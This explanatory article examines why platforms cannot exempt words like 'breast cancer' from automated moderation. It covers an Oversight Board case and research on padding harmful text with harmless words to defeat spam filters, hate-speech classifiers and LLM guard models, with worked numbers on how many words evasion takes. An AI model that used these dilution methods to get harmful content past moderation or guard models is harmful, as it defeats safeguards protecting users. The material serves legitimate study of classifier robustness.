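# Keyword evasion of content classifiers: why platforms cannot simply exempt sensitive words from automated moderation

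## What does automated moderation do, and why did it remove a breast cancer post?

Social media platforms enforce their rules about what people may post largely with software. They rely heavily on content classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a given rule. Classifiers sometimes misjudge medical information, because a picture that teaches women to recognise breast cancer can closely resemble a picture that the rules forbid. A platform could try to prevent such mistakes with a keyword exemption, an instruction that automated moderation should not act on posts containing a given word or phrase, such as "breast cancer". Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021, has rejected this remedy because people add such words to rule-breaking posts to get them past the software. This practice is called keyword evasion, and an evader is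 someone who alters a rule-breaking post so that automated moderation will let it through.

Meta gave this reason in a dispute over an Instagram post. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture for Pink October, an international breast cancer awareness campaign. The picture had "Breast Cancer" written in Portuguese at the top left and contained eight photographs of symptoms, with short descriptions such as "ripples" and "wounds" underneath. Five showed uncovered female nipples, and in the other three the nipples were out of shot or covered by a hand. These details come from *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a January 2021 ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its most difficult moderation decisions.

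The user wrote no caption. All the wording was text overlay, meaning words placed on an image or video. A program that read only captions would have found no sign of the picture's purpose.

A classifier that Meta had trained to find nudity in photographs flagged the post, and the company's systems removed it without human involvement. The user appealed to Meta and then to the Board. On 1 December 2020, after the campaign month had ended, the Board announced that it had taken the case. The same day, Meta stated in *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020) that it had removed the post in error and had restored it. According to the Board, Meta learned of the error only because the Board pointed it out.

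Meta's rules already allowed the picture when Instagram removed it. The company's Community Standards, which also apply to Instagram, ban images of real nude adults and count uncovered female nipples as nudity. But they contain a context exception, which permits otherwise banned material for a stated purpose, in this case health, and they give "breast cancer awareness" as an example. The removal notice quoted Instagram's shorter guidelines, which mentioned mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but not breast cancer awareness. This gave the user the impression that Instagram banned such pictures altogether.

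### From a score to a removal

Meta removes millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically, according to its *How technology detects violations*. The company's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two steps in this process. A model first predicts, for example, whether a post is hate speech. A separate system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to human reviewers.

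The prediction is a score, the classifier's estimate for that post. The platform acts when the score is above a threshold, and it can set different thresholds for different actions. As an invented example, suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the platform removes posts that score above 0.95 and sends those between 0.60 and 0.95 to human reviewers. A post that scores 0.97 comes down immediately. A post that scores 0.70 stays up while it waits for review. A post that scores 0.30 stays up, and probably nobody at the company looks at it unless a user reports it.

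*How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020), written by two Meta directors, described the company's moderation practice two months before the Brazilian post. When Meta's automated systems were nearly certain that a post broke the rules, they might remove it. When they were less certain, they queued it for human reviewers, ranked by how fast it was spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely it was to be a violation. The announcement also extended an approach Meta had long used for spam, in which automated systems check posts first, to every kind of violation.

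Engineers train a classifier on posts that human reviewers have already judged, and the program picks up whatever patterns separate the posts reviewers removed from those they left alone. The score comes from these patterns, not from the text of the rules, so an exception in the rules affects the score only if the training examples include enough posts to which reviewers applied it.

Any threshold a platform sets will misclassify some posts. A false positive is a permitted post that the platform treats as rule-breaking, and a false negative is a rule-breaking post that the classifier lets through. If the classifier is unchanged, a lower threshold means fewer false negatives and more false positives. In October 2023, after the Hamas-led attack on Israel and the start of Israel's campaign in Gaza, Meta deliberately accepted this trade-off by lowering the thresholds of its classifier for violent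 and graphic material for posts from Israel and Gaza. According to the Oversight Board's December 2023 decision *Al-Shifa Hospital*, the change was expected to reduce missed violations but increase wrongful removals of permitted posts about the war. The post in that case was a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near a hospital. Meta's systems removed it, and Meta later restored it behind a warning screen.

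Wrongly removing a permitted post does much more harm than wrongly flagging it for review. A flagged post stays up, and the mistake takes only a little of a reviewer's time. If the post is removed, its author has to appeal to get it back, and the appeal may not reach a person. In the Al-Shifa case, Meta's systems rejected the author's appeal automatically because the classifiers still gave a high confidence score that the video broke the rules. Human review arranged this way catches cases where the classifier's confidence is low, but does little to correct mistakes made with high confidence.

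The breast cancer picture seems to have been one of those. Neither Meta nor the Board gave its score, but if the company followed the practice that King and Gotimer described, the score must have been very high. A high score would have been correct, since the classifier's job was to find nudity and five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. The error was to assume that a picture showing nudity breaks the rule on nudity, because that also depends on the purpose of the post. A more accurate nudity detector would have made the same mistake, perhaps with a higher score.

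Meta has since changed its systems. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to more advanced AI models, which take over enforcement in an area once they have consistently outperformed the existing systems in tests, while people keep making the most complex decisions. Problems with health posts have continued. In the open letter *ADD YOUR NAME* (2026), the British charity Breast Cancer Now complains that Meta's platforms deleted its breast-checking posts or hid them behind a "sensitive content" screen in October 2026, although the nudity policy allows them.

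### What the Oversight Board decided and recommended

Meta asked the Board to drop the case, arguing that no disagreement remained because it had restored the post. It also argued that the Board should consider the outcome of enforcement and not the method, which would have made it irrelevant whether a program or a person had made the mistake. The Board rejected the first argument because the user and Meta had disagreed when the user ran out of appeals, and because restoring the post in December was too late for the campaign month. Despite the second argument, the Board centred its ruling on the method.

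On 28 January 2021, the Board overturned the removal, finding that the picture clearly fell within the exception for breast cancer awareness. It accepted that automated tools are essential for detecting posts that may break the rules, but objected to enforcement that relies solely on tools with a limited ability to understand context. It added that the resulting errors are likely to affect mostly women, because the rules treat female and male nipples differently.

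Meta had defended its nudity rule partly as a protection against child abuse images and intimate pictures shared without consent. The Board agreed that such material may call for very fast automatic removal. But separate rules already ban it, and the health exception does not apply to them. The Board therefore wanted Meta to remove such images under those rules rather than by enforcing the adult nudity rule too broadly.

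The order to leave the post up was binding on Meta. The Board's further recommendations were not. In the full text, *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA*, the Board asked the company to:

- improve the automated detection of images with text overlay, so that posts about breast cancer symptoms are not wrongly flagged for review;
- let users appeal to a human reviewer when an automated system finds that their post breaks the nudity rule;
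- run a continuous internal audit of a statistically representative sample of automated removals, in order to reverse mistakes and learn from them;
- tell users which specific rule it applied, and whether automation took the action;
- publish the number of automated removals under each rule, and the share that human review later reversed.

Published accounts conflict on whether Meta carried out the request on appeals. Meta answered in February 2021 that reviewers already handled most appeals, and that anyone could have a nudity removal reviewed by a person except when the pandemic left the company short of staff. In its July 2021 update, Facebook (2021) marked the recommendation as fully implemented, but added that automation can help determine which appeals to close without further review when capacity is short. The Board evidently did not accept this. It recorded in *Breast Self-Exam*,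 a later case about a video that taught women to check their breasts, that Meta had declined the recommendation after assessing its feasibility.

The audit matters because appeals are a poor measure of error. They reveal only the mistakes that somebody contests, and only while the appeals process is running. In *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA*, which the Brazilian research centre sent to the Board during the case, Monteiro, Martins and colleagues showed how much the figures can change when appeals are unavailable. In the first quarter of 2020, Instagram restored 108,300 pieces of content that it had acted on under its nudity rule. In the second and third quarters, when the pandemic had made user appeals unavailable, it restored 3,300 and 3,200. Monteiro and colleagues concluded that around 100,000 wrongly removed pieces had probably stayed down.

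That estimate is rough because it assumes Instagram acted on about as much permitted content in the later quarters as in the first. Still, the drop is far too large for better classifiers to explain, and it coincided with the loss of appeals. A representative sample would have shown the error rate in each quarter, whether or not anyone appealed. In February 2021, Facebook responded individually to the Board's other requests on automation, but its reply had no entry for the audit. Meta later described the audit as work it already does, but according to the Board's self-examination decision, it published nothing to demonstrate this.

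### Meta's reply about the words "breast cancer"

The recommendation on text overlay rested on the Board's statement that Meta's technology "failed to recognize the words" at the top left of the picture. If that was the fault, the solution is to build software that reads words on images better, in Portuguese as well as English.

Meta replied on 25 February 2021, accepting the recommendation but rejecting the explanation for the error. It wrote that its systems were wrong to remove the post, but "not because they didn't recognize the words 'breast cancer.'" Meta said its models take text overlays into account when predicting whether content breaks the rules.

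The Board and Meta gave conflicting accounts of whether the system recognised the words overlaid on the image. For such words to save a post, software has to extract them, and the classifier then has to give them enough weight to offset what the photographs show. The Board's wording suggests that the extraction failed. According to Meta, the system recognised the words, but they did not lower the score enough. The Board did not explain how it knew what the software had recognised. In summarising Meta's submission, the Board said only that the automated process had failed to determine that the post had an educational or medical purpose, which is consistent with either account. Meta runs the system and was better placed to know, but it published nothing that would let an outsider check. If Meta is right, extracting the text more accurately would not by itself have kept the picture up.

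According to Meta, its software can read "breast cancer" on an image, but the company could not train its system to "ignore everything that says 'breast cancer.'" It had observed "patterns of abuse" in which people mention "breast cancer" or "cervix cancer" to confuse or evade its systems. Meta relied instead on classifiers that learn from examples that reviewers have confirmed, and it conceded that breast cancer posts supply few of these.

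Meta ruled out letting the phrase alone decide whether a post stays up, but it did not rule out using the phrase as one piece of evidence among several. The disagreement is over how much weight moderation systems can safely give to a word that anyone can type. By July 2021, Meta reported that it had launched "keyword-based improvements" and was developing a further model to recognise nudity in a health context.

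Meta's reply also distinguished between wrongly flagging a post for review and wrongly removing it. The Board had asked for fewer health posts to be wrongly flagged, although the software had removed this one outright. Meta said it wanted to avoid both errors but gave priority to preventing wrongful removals, because reviewers assess a flagged post before the company takes any action. It promised more manual review where its automated decisions were less certain. This would help with posts that received middling scores, but it would not have helped with this picture if its score was as high as the automatic removal suggests.

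Meta did not disclose how it had measured the abuse, how many cases it had seen, over what period, or what share they made up of all posts that mention the two cancers. It also did not explain how it told evaders from people who were writing about cancer and broke the nudity rule by accident. It wrote only that people "try" to confuse the systems, and did not say whether the added words had worked. Meta repeated the passage in its July 2021 update without adding a figure.

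The remaining evidence is a statement from Meta, the only company with access to the data. "Cervix cancer" had nothing to do with the Brazilian post, so Meta was probably reporting something its staff had seen rather than inventing an excuse. But it also had an interest in putting part of the blame on abusers. Its statement is decent evidence that attempts occur, but doesn't show how common they are.

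How Meta counted evasion attempts would matter as much as the number. If it counted them among removed posts, it counted mainly failures, because a successful attempt is a false negative and the post stays up. Reviewers would have to check a random sample of the posts that mention breast cancer and are still on the platform to find the successes. That sample and one of removed posts would together show the ratio of genuine health posts to abusive ones. An outsider would need that ratio to judge how much harm an exemption would do, and Meta has given neither number in its replies to the Board.

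## Why does adding harmless words lower a classifier's score?

Meta reported that people add "breast cancer" to rule-breaking posts, but did not say whether the added words get the posts through moderation. Experiments on spam filters and hate speech classifiers show that adding harmless words can get a text through. Many classifiers weigh all the words in a text together, and words that usually appear in permitted texts lower the score. An evader can exploit this with benign padding, which means adding harmless words to a rule-breaking post while leaving its harmful part intact.

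The effect is easiest to see in the naive Bayes filter, a simple statistical program that was once the most popular kind of spam filter. It adds up one number for each word to get a score, so it is possible to calculate exactly how much an added word changes the score.

### How each word changes the score

A naive Bayes filter learns from messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. It records how often each word occurs in the two groups. It then uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to estimate how likely a new message is to be spam. The filter is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each group. That is false, since a message containing "breast" is more likely than most to contain "cancer", but it lets the filter simply multiply the words' probabilities together. Taking logarithms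 turns the multiplication into addition. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the result as:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{legit}\mid X)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(X_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

$X$ stands for the message's features $X_1$ to $X_n$, most of which are words. The left-hand side is the log-odds that the message is spam. Log-odds of 0 mean that the message is equally likely to be spam or legitimate, and higher values mean that it is more likely to be spam. Log-odds of $L$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-L})$.

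The first term on the right is the score before the filter processes any words. It depends only on how common spam is. If 1 message in 100 were spam, the term would be log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6.

Each term in the sum is the weight of one word, which depends on how often the word occurs in spam relative to legitimate mail. A word more common in spam has a positive weight and raises the score. A word equally common in both has a weight of zero, and a word more common in legitimate mail has a negative weight and lowers the score.

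The same arithmetic works for a content classifier if "rule-breaking" replaces "spam" and "permitted" replaces "legitimate". Suppose 1 post in 100 on a platform breaks a rule, so a post's log-odds start at −4.6. If the weights of the harmful words in a post add up to 7.6, its log-odds are −4.6 + 7.6 = 3, a probability of 0.953. The platform removes anything above 0.9, so it removes this post.

Now suppose the author adds harmless words, each of which occurs in 33 of every 1,000 permitted posts but only 20 of every 1,000 rule-breaking ones. Each has a weight of log(20/33), or −0.5.

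| Harmless words added | Log-odds | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.953 | removed |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.924 | removed |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.881 | stays up |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.500 | stays up |

Adding two harmless words is enough to bring the post under the threshold. The harmful words are all still there with their full weights, and a reader would find the post just as harmful as before.

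In the posts the classifier learned from, the added words were a sign that a post was permitted, because people used them when they had something permitted to say. An evader uses them to lower the score, so they are no longer reliable evidence of what kind of post it is. Naive Bayes makes the problem worse by treating each word as independent evidence. Words on the same subject tend to appear together, so the second and third add little information, but the classifier counts each of them in full.

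Setting a high threshold to avoid removing permitted posts also makes padding easier. If the platform in the example removed only posts scoring above 0.95, one harmless word would be enough to avoid removal. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a setting that blocked less legitimate mail, using real email, the filters became more vulnerable. This matters for automatic removal, for which Meta has described requiring near certainty.

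Negative weights also protect genuine posts. If Meta's account of the Brazilian picture is right, a more negative weight for "breast cancer" might have prevented its removal, but would also have lowered the score of any rule-breaking picture with the same words. A keyword exemption is equivalent to a negative weight so large that no other evidence can outweigh it.

### How many words a spammer needed

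Lowd and Meek measured how much padding it would take to defeat a realistic filter. Their data came from Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, where volunteers labelled some of the messages they received. The researchers trained and tuned their filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May. The filters used just under 290,000 features, including words and details from the message headers.

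One of the two filters used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression. Both add up weights and compare the total with a threshold, but they learn the weights differently. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight separately, based on how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, whereas a maximum entropy filter adjusts all the weights together to separate the two kinds of mail as well as it can.

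Lowd and Meek set both thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate, though some of it reflected users' labelling errors. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. On this scale, adding words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

The table shows how many words that took. The first three rows are for attackers who had to guess which words would help. In the last two, attackers could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them.

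| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| Common in everyday English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Typical of ordinary writing and rarer in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| With feedback from about 3,000 to 4,000 tests | 59 | 20 |
| With feedback from about 60,000 to 70,000 tests | 29 | 9 |

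The ranges reflect different collections of English text, such as news articles and transcribed speech. The figures for guessed words are estimates from typical weights, and some exceed the length of Lowd and Meek's starting list. Still, the rows differ enough to show that the choice of words matters much more than their number.

Random dictionary words failed because, on average, they had positive weights, so adding more of them made a message look more like spam. By then, spam made up most email, and many spammers were padding their messages with random words. As a result, an unusual dictionary word had become slightly more typical of spam than of legitimate mail.

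Other researchers had found much the same, with exceptions. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published tests, including one of his own in which only 0.04% of spam padded with random words got through. Wittel and Wu (2004) found that adding 100 random words to each message defeated the SpamBayes filter but not CRM-114. Critics objected that the pair's test messages had very little header information, which most such filters rely on. Graham-Cumming also noticed that companies' views on padding matched their products. Two sellers of other kinds of filter said it worked against Bayesian filters, while a seller of a Bayesian filter said it had little effect.

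Paul Graham, who helped popularise Bayesian spam filtering, argued in 2002 that spammers would need "especially innocent words", such as the names of the recipient's friends or terms from the recipient's work, which a spammer couldn't know because they differ from person to person. This defence requires a separate filter for each user, but Lowd and Meek had too few labelled messages per user and trained one filter for everybody. A platform that applies one set of rules to all its users is in a similar position, because the same words make a post look innocent whoever posts it. Some of these words aren't hard to guess, since Meta's published rules give breast cancer awareness as an example of a permitted purpose.

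Feedback is also harder to withhold on a social platform. Graham-Cumming advised email providers to keep spammers from learning which messages had arrived, for example by disabling remote images. But people who post on Instagram can see whether their posts are still up. The fuller explanations that the Oversight Board wanted Meta to give would help wrongly moderated users appeal, but might also help evaders learn how the system works.

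The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but in one respect easier to fool. With the same share of legitimate mail blocked, it missed 31% less spam, but it relied more heavily on a few very informative words. Its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so adding a single word could move the median blocked spam message almost two thirds of the way to the threshold. Attackers could find such words with feedback but were unlikely to find them without it. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter to keep its weights smaller, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter remained more vulnerable than naive Bayes. They expected that shrinking the weights further would make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

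### What retraining repaired

Frequently retraining the filters was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. Once spammers overuse a harmless word, it starts to appear in the labelled spam, and the next retraining moves its weight towards zero or makes it positive.

To test this, they split their 10,000 test messages in half. They padded each spam message in one half with words from lists of 1,000 words found using feedback, stopping once the message got through. They added multiple copies of this half to the training data so that it would count for more against the 500,000 older messages. They then used the other half to compare the filters before and after retraining.

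Before retraining, padding spam with words from the quicker search cut the amount that naive Bayes blocked by 63%, and words from the more thorough search cut it by 87%. For the maximum entropy filter, the reduction was more than 99% in both cases. After retraining, both filters blocked padded spam about as well as they had blocked the original spam, and sometimes slightly better. They performed no worse on unpadded spam.

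This test favoured the retrained filters, as Lowd and Meek acknowledged by calling the experiments preliminary. The padding came from the same word lists the filters had just learned from, whereas a real spammer would look for new words. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of copies that gave the best results on the test data. They wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words.

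Retraining can also harm honest users, which the results on blocked spam do not measure. A word that loses its negative weight stops helping the legitimate messages that contain it. In a 2004 study that Graham-Cumming describes, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, and the rest were legitimate. If evaders used "breast cancer" often enough, a platform that retrained its classifier on their posts could similarly remove more genuine health posts. The size of this effect would depend on the ratio of genuine to abusive posts.

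### The same weakness in hate speech classifiers

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), published thirteen years after Lowd and Meek's study, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues tested whether padding also worked against hate speech classifiers. They rebuilt seven models from four earlier papers, five that read words and two that read short sequences of characters. Most were trained on tweets, and the two character models were trained on comments by Wikipedia editors. The researchers added 10 to 50 harmless words to the end of every hateful text in the test data without changing the original wording.

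They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Suppose a test contains 100 hateful texts, and a classifier flags 80 of them along with 20 harmless ones. Precision and recall are both 0.8, and so is F1. If padding the hateful texts with harmless words then hides 60 of the 80 from the classifier, recall drops to 0.2. Precision drops to 0.5, because the 20 false positives are now half of everything the classifier flags. F1 falls to 0.29.

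Gröndahl and colleagues tried two kinds of padding: common English words, and words typical of the non-hateful texts in each model's training data. The second kind was at least slightly more effective against every model, but it requires some knowledge of the training data, or a good guess about it. The table gives the F1 scores for the second kind. The last column shows the results after adversarial training, which trains a classifier on examples altered as evaders alter them.

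| Model and training texts | No padding | With padding | With padding, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Simple neural network on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Convolutional-recurrent network, hateful tweets against all others | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional-recurrent network, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
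| Convolutional-recurrent network, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Recurrent network, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on words, three classes of tweets | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Six of the seven models lost at least a quarter of their F1 score, and three of them lost more than three quarters. Reading characters instead of words helped against misspellings but did not generally protect against padding. Adversarial training restored most of the loss in all six, although the model that had fallen to 0.01 recovered only to 0.27. Like retraining a spam filter, it works because the padding words then appear in hateful examples too, so they stop being evidence that a text is harmless. As in the spam experiment, the test padding came from the same source as the training padding.

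Padding barely affected the last model in the table. Adding common English words lowered its F1 score only from 0.50 to 0.48. This model sorted tweets into three classes instead of two: 1,430 hateful tweets, 19,190 that were offensive but not hateful, and 4,163 that were neither. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute its resistance to the large "offensive" class. The most likely alternative label for a hateful tweet was "offensive", and everyday words are not typical of offensive tweets, so adding them did little to move a tweet into that class.

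Another model, trained on the same tweets but with the offensive and inoffensive ones merged into a single class, saw its score fall almost to zero. The two models also differed in design, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The three-class model is still a poor one to copy. Its F1 score was mediocre to begin with, and adversarial training lowered it further, probably because there were so few hateful tweets in the training data.

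Gröndahl and colleagues also tested the 2018 version of Google's Perspective, a commercial service that scores comments for "toxicity" from 0 to 1. By combining padding with another alteration, they reduced the scores of nine abusive sentences from 0.88 or more to 0.37 or less. Perspective labelled anything below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google retrained the model over the years without publishing a record of the changes, and that the service closes at the end of 2026. Researchers will then be unable to check whether later versions still had the weakness.

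### Why harmful and harmless additions are not equivalent

Gröndahl and colleagues trace the problem to an asymmetry between hateful and ordinary text. Adding a hateful sentence to an ordinary text makes the text hateful, but adding an ordinary sentence to a hateful text usually leaves it hateful. The presence of hateful material matters, regardless of how much of the text it fills. A classifier that adds up weights treats the two additions as equivalent, because a negative weight cancels a positive one of the same size, so it classifies text by what the researchers call "*prevalence* instead of *presence*".

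They recommend treating the task as detection instead, by looking for signs of hate and ignoring everything else. If a program counts only evidence against a text, adding harmless words cannot lower the score. Later researchers have built text classifiers on this principle.

But looking only for bad signs leads to false positives. Perspective gave "I love you" a score of 0.02, which rose to 0.77 when Gröndahl and colleagues inserted a swear word. The new sentence was ruder but not hateful, as the affectionate words around the swear word showed. Similarly, Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective tended to label counterspeech, in which people respond to hate in order to oppose it, as hateful.

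The asymmetry therefore holds for padding, which has no bearing on the harmful part, but not for harmless additions that change what the text means. For example, a slur followed by "is a word nobody should use" is a different statement from the slur alone. Gröndahl and colleagues allow for this when they write that added non-hateful material "may" not change a text's status, whereas added hateful material will.

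Context exceptions require some harmless words to change a classifier's decision. For example, a picture of breast cancer symptoms may stay up because harmless words explain its purpose. A classifier that ignored all harmless additions would resist evasion, but it could not apply this exception. To do both, it has to determine whether the words "breast cancer" describe the picture or just appear with it, and a sum of separate weights doesn't contain that information.

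### Why neural networks inherit the problem

Modern classifiers are neural networks, which can in principle learn how words relate to one another. But many still add or average evidence at some stage, so padding a text with harmless words can lower its score.

One example is fastText, a text classifier that Facebook's research laboratory published in 2016. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) describes how the program represents each word as a list of numbers, averages the lists, and passes the result to a linear classifier, which computes the same kind of weighted sum that the spam filters used. The method was popular because it could learn from more than a billion words in under ten minutes and often matched the accuracy of much slower networks in tests of sentiment and topic classification. Because the classifier is linear, the score of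 the averaged list equals the average of the words' individual scores. Each word therefore still has its own weight, divided by the length of the text.

Neutral words lower a classifier's score if it averages the scores of individual words, but not if it adds them. Suppose four words score 8, 8, 0 and 0, where 8 is strongly harmful and 0 is neutral. Their sum is 16 and their average is 4. Four more neutral words reduce the average to 2 but leave the sum at 16. The highest score, which measures the presence of harmful words, stays at 8. A naive Bayes filter adds word scores, so an evader needs words that are typical of permitted posts to lower the total.

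*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) measured this effect in its own detector, which averages a harm score over a whole text. Adding harmless sentences to harmful requests lowered the average from 7.86 to −3.8, below the detector's threshold. The requests were still easy to tell apart from entirely harmless texts, which scored about −23.7, but the detector missed them because its threshold was too high for diluted text.

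Most current language models use a more selective kind of averaging called attention. The network gives each word a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. One word can receive nearly all of it if it seems important, which lets the network focus on one harmful phrase in a longer text. But Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that every word's share must shrink towards zero as a text grows. The network calculates the shares from relevance scores, and there is a finite gap, $\delta$, between the highest and lowest possible scores. In a text of $n$ words, no word's share can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$ at the standard setting.

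If one harmful word has a relevance score 5 points higher than every other word, it receives 94% of the attention among 10 other words, 60% among 100, and 13% among 1,000. A gap of 5 is realistic. When Veličković and colleagues ran a long piece of computer code through two of Google's Gemma models, the average gaps were 5.7 and 5.8.

The proof shows that attention must spread out, but it doesn't show that this must make a classifier fail. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a network can learn to represent irrelevant words in a form that its next step discards. The harmful word then gets a smaller share of the attention, but no signal from the other words competes with it. Experiments so far suggest that most real classifiers have learned to do this only partly.

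The most direct evidence comes from *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), which tested 15 configurations of guard models, classifiers that check what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. The study placed harmful passages in neutral text from Wikipedia. As the total length increased from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of harmful texts that the models flagged fell by an average of 50 percentage points. Their accuracy on harmless texts hardly changed, so the drop was not simply a general failure on long inputs.

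To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues also filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage. Recall fell by only 18 points, compared with 51 for the neutral filler. In the six models whose internals they examined, the harmful passage's share of attention dropped to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the filler grew, and the score for "unsafe" fell relative to the score for "safe".

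Social media posts are much shorter than 32,000 words, and guard models do a different job from Meta's classifiers. But some of the decline appeared in much shorter texts. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, flagged 66% of the harmful texts at about 250 words and 38% at about 1,000. Over the full range of lengths, WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to almost nothing, while the recall of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 84% to 69%. Dilution is evidently a common weakness, but its severity depends on how developers build and train the model.

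Asking a model to find the harmful part, as Gröndahl and colleagues recommended, does not by itself remove the problem. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three language models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were harmful. When they added harmless sentences without changing the number of harmful ones, the models missed more of the harmful sentences and wrongly picked out more harmless ones, though their estimates of how many were harmful stayed roughly right. The test used small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and much stronger models now exist.

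*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) found that added words and sentences still misled spam detectors built on the language models BERT and GPT-2, which in the worst cases flagged no spam at all. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) found that the moderation services companies now offer remain weak against people who deliberately alter hateful text, and that OpenAI's newer moderation model is only slightly more robust than the one it replaced.

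## What happens if a platform exempts posts that contain a given word?

A request to "exempt" health posts could mean any of five changes. The platform could stop its automated systems from acting on any post that contains "breast cancer". It could hide the phrase from the classifier, or require a higher score before removing a post that contains it. It could send such posts to human reviewers instead of removing them. Or it could train the classifier to recognize when the phrase indicates a permitted post. These changes differ widely in how much they help evaders and how much they help people who are genuinely discussing cancer.

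### What "exempt" can mean

A full exemption, under which automated systems never act on a post containing the phrase, helps evaders most. With an ordinary classifier, a more blatant post needs more harmless text added to get through, but under a full exemption the same two words protect every post, including those the classifier rates most likely to break the rules. Genuine posters also benefit a lot, since no classifier can wrongly remove a post that names the disease. But the protection depends entirely on wording, so a picture of the same symptoms with no text, or with text in a language the platform had not included, would not be protected.

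Hiding the phrase from the classifier does not help evaders, because adding it to a post no longer changes the score. Whether it helps genuine posters depends on what the classifier had learned. If "breast" was common in the posts reviewers removed, the phrase may have been raising the scores of health posts, and hiding it would lower them. Researchers have tried this remedy for the names of identity groups, which some classifiers had wrongly learned to treat as signs of abuse. If the phrase had been lowering scores, hiding it would lead to more wrongful removals. If Meta's account of the error is right, hiding the phrase would not have kept the Brazilian picture up, because the classifier would have had even less evidence to weigh against the photographs.

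Requiring a higher score to remove posts that contain the phrase has the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount from their log-odds. In the earlier padding example, the platform removed posts with a probability above 0.9, or log-odds of 2.2. If it raised the threshold to 0.99, or log-odds of 4.6, for posts with the phrase, adding the phrase would offset 2.4 points, about as much as five of the harmless words in that example. An evader could save only posts that score between the two thresholds, and repeating the phrase would not raise the threshold further. The same limit applies to genuine posts, so a higher threshold might not have saved the Brazilian picture.

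Sending posts to human reviewers gives an evader some extra time before removal and a chance that the reviewer makes a mistake. A genuine post stays up unless the reviewer misjudges it, and the platform pays for the extra reviews. Instagram has used text about breast cancer to identify posts for human review since July 2021, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*.

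Training the classifier to use context is the most ambitious of the five. Ideally, the phrase would lower the score of a picture with labelled symptoms but not of one with nothing medical in it. An evader would then have to imitate a health post in other ways too, which takes more work and may spoil the post for its intended audience. Genuine posters would benefit to the extent that the classifier had learned from posts like theirs, which are scarce. If the classifier learns only that the phrase is common in permitted posts, anyone can still get a lower score by typing it.

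### A worked example

Invented numbers can help compare the gains and losses of a full exemption. Suppose that 10,000 genuine posts a month contain the phrase "breast cancer", and the platform's classifier wrongly removes 20% of them. In the same month, users upload 1,000,000 posts that break the nudity rule, and the classifier catches 95% of those. The second group is much larger because Meta told the Oversight Board that breast cancer posts on Instagram are very few compared with nudity posts that break its rules.

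A full exemption saves 2,000 genuine posts a month, whatever evaders do. Its cost depends on how many rule-breaking posts carry the phrase. If 0.01% do, that is 100 posts. The classifier would have caught 95 of them, so 95 more get through. If 1% do, 9,500 more get through. The two kinds of error balance at the share $s$ for which

$$1{,}000{,}000\times s\times 0.95=2{,}000$$

which gives an $s$ of about 0.21%, or one rule-breaking post in 475.

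The table extends the calculation to higher shares. It also shows what would happen if the platform sent the same posts to human reviewers instead of exempting them.

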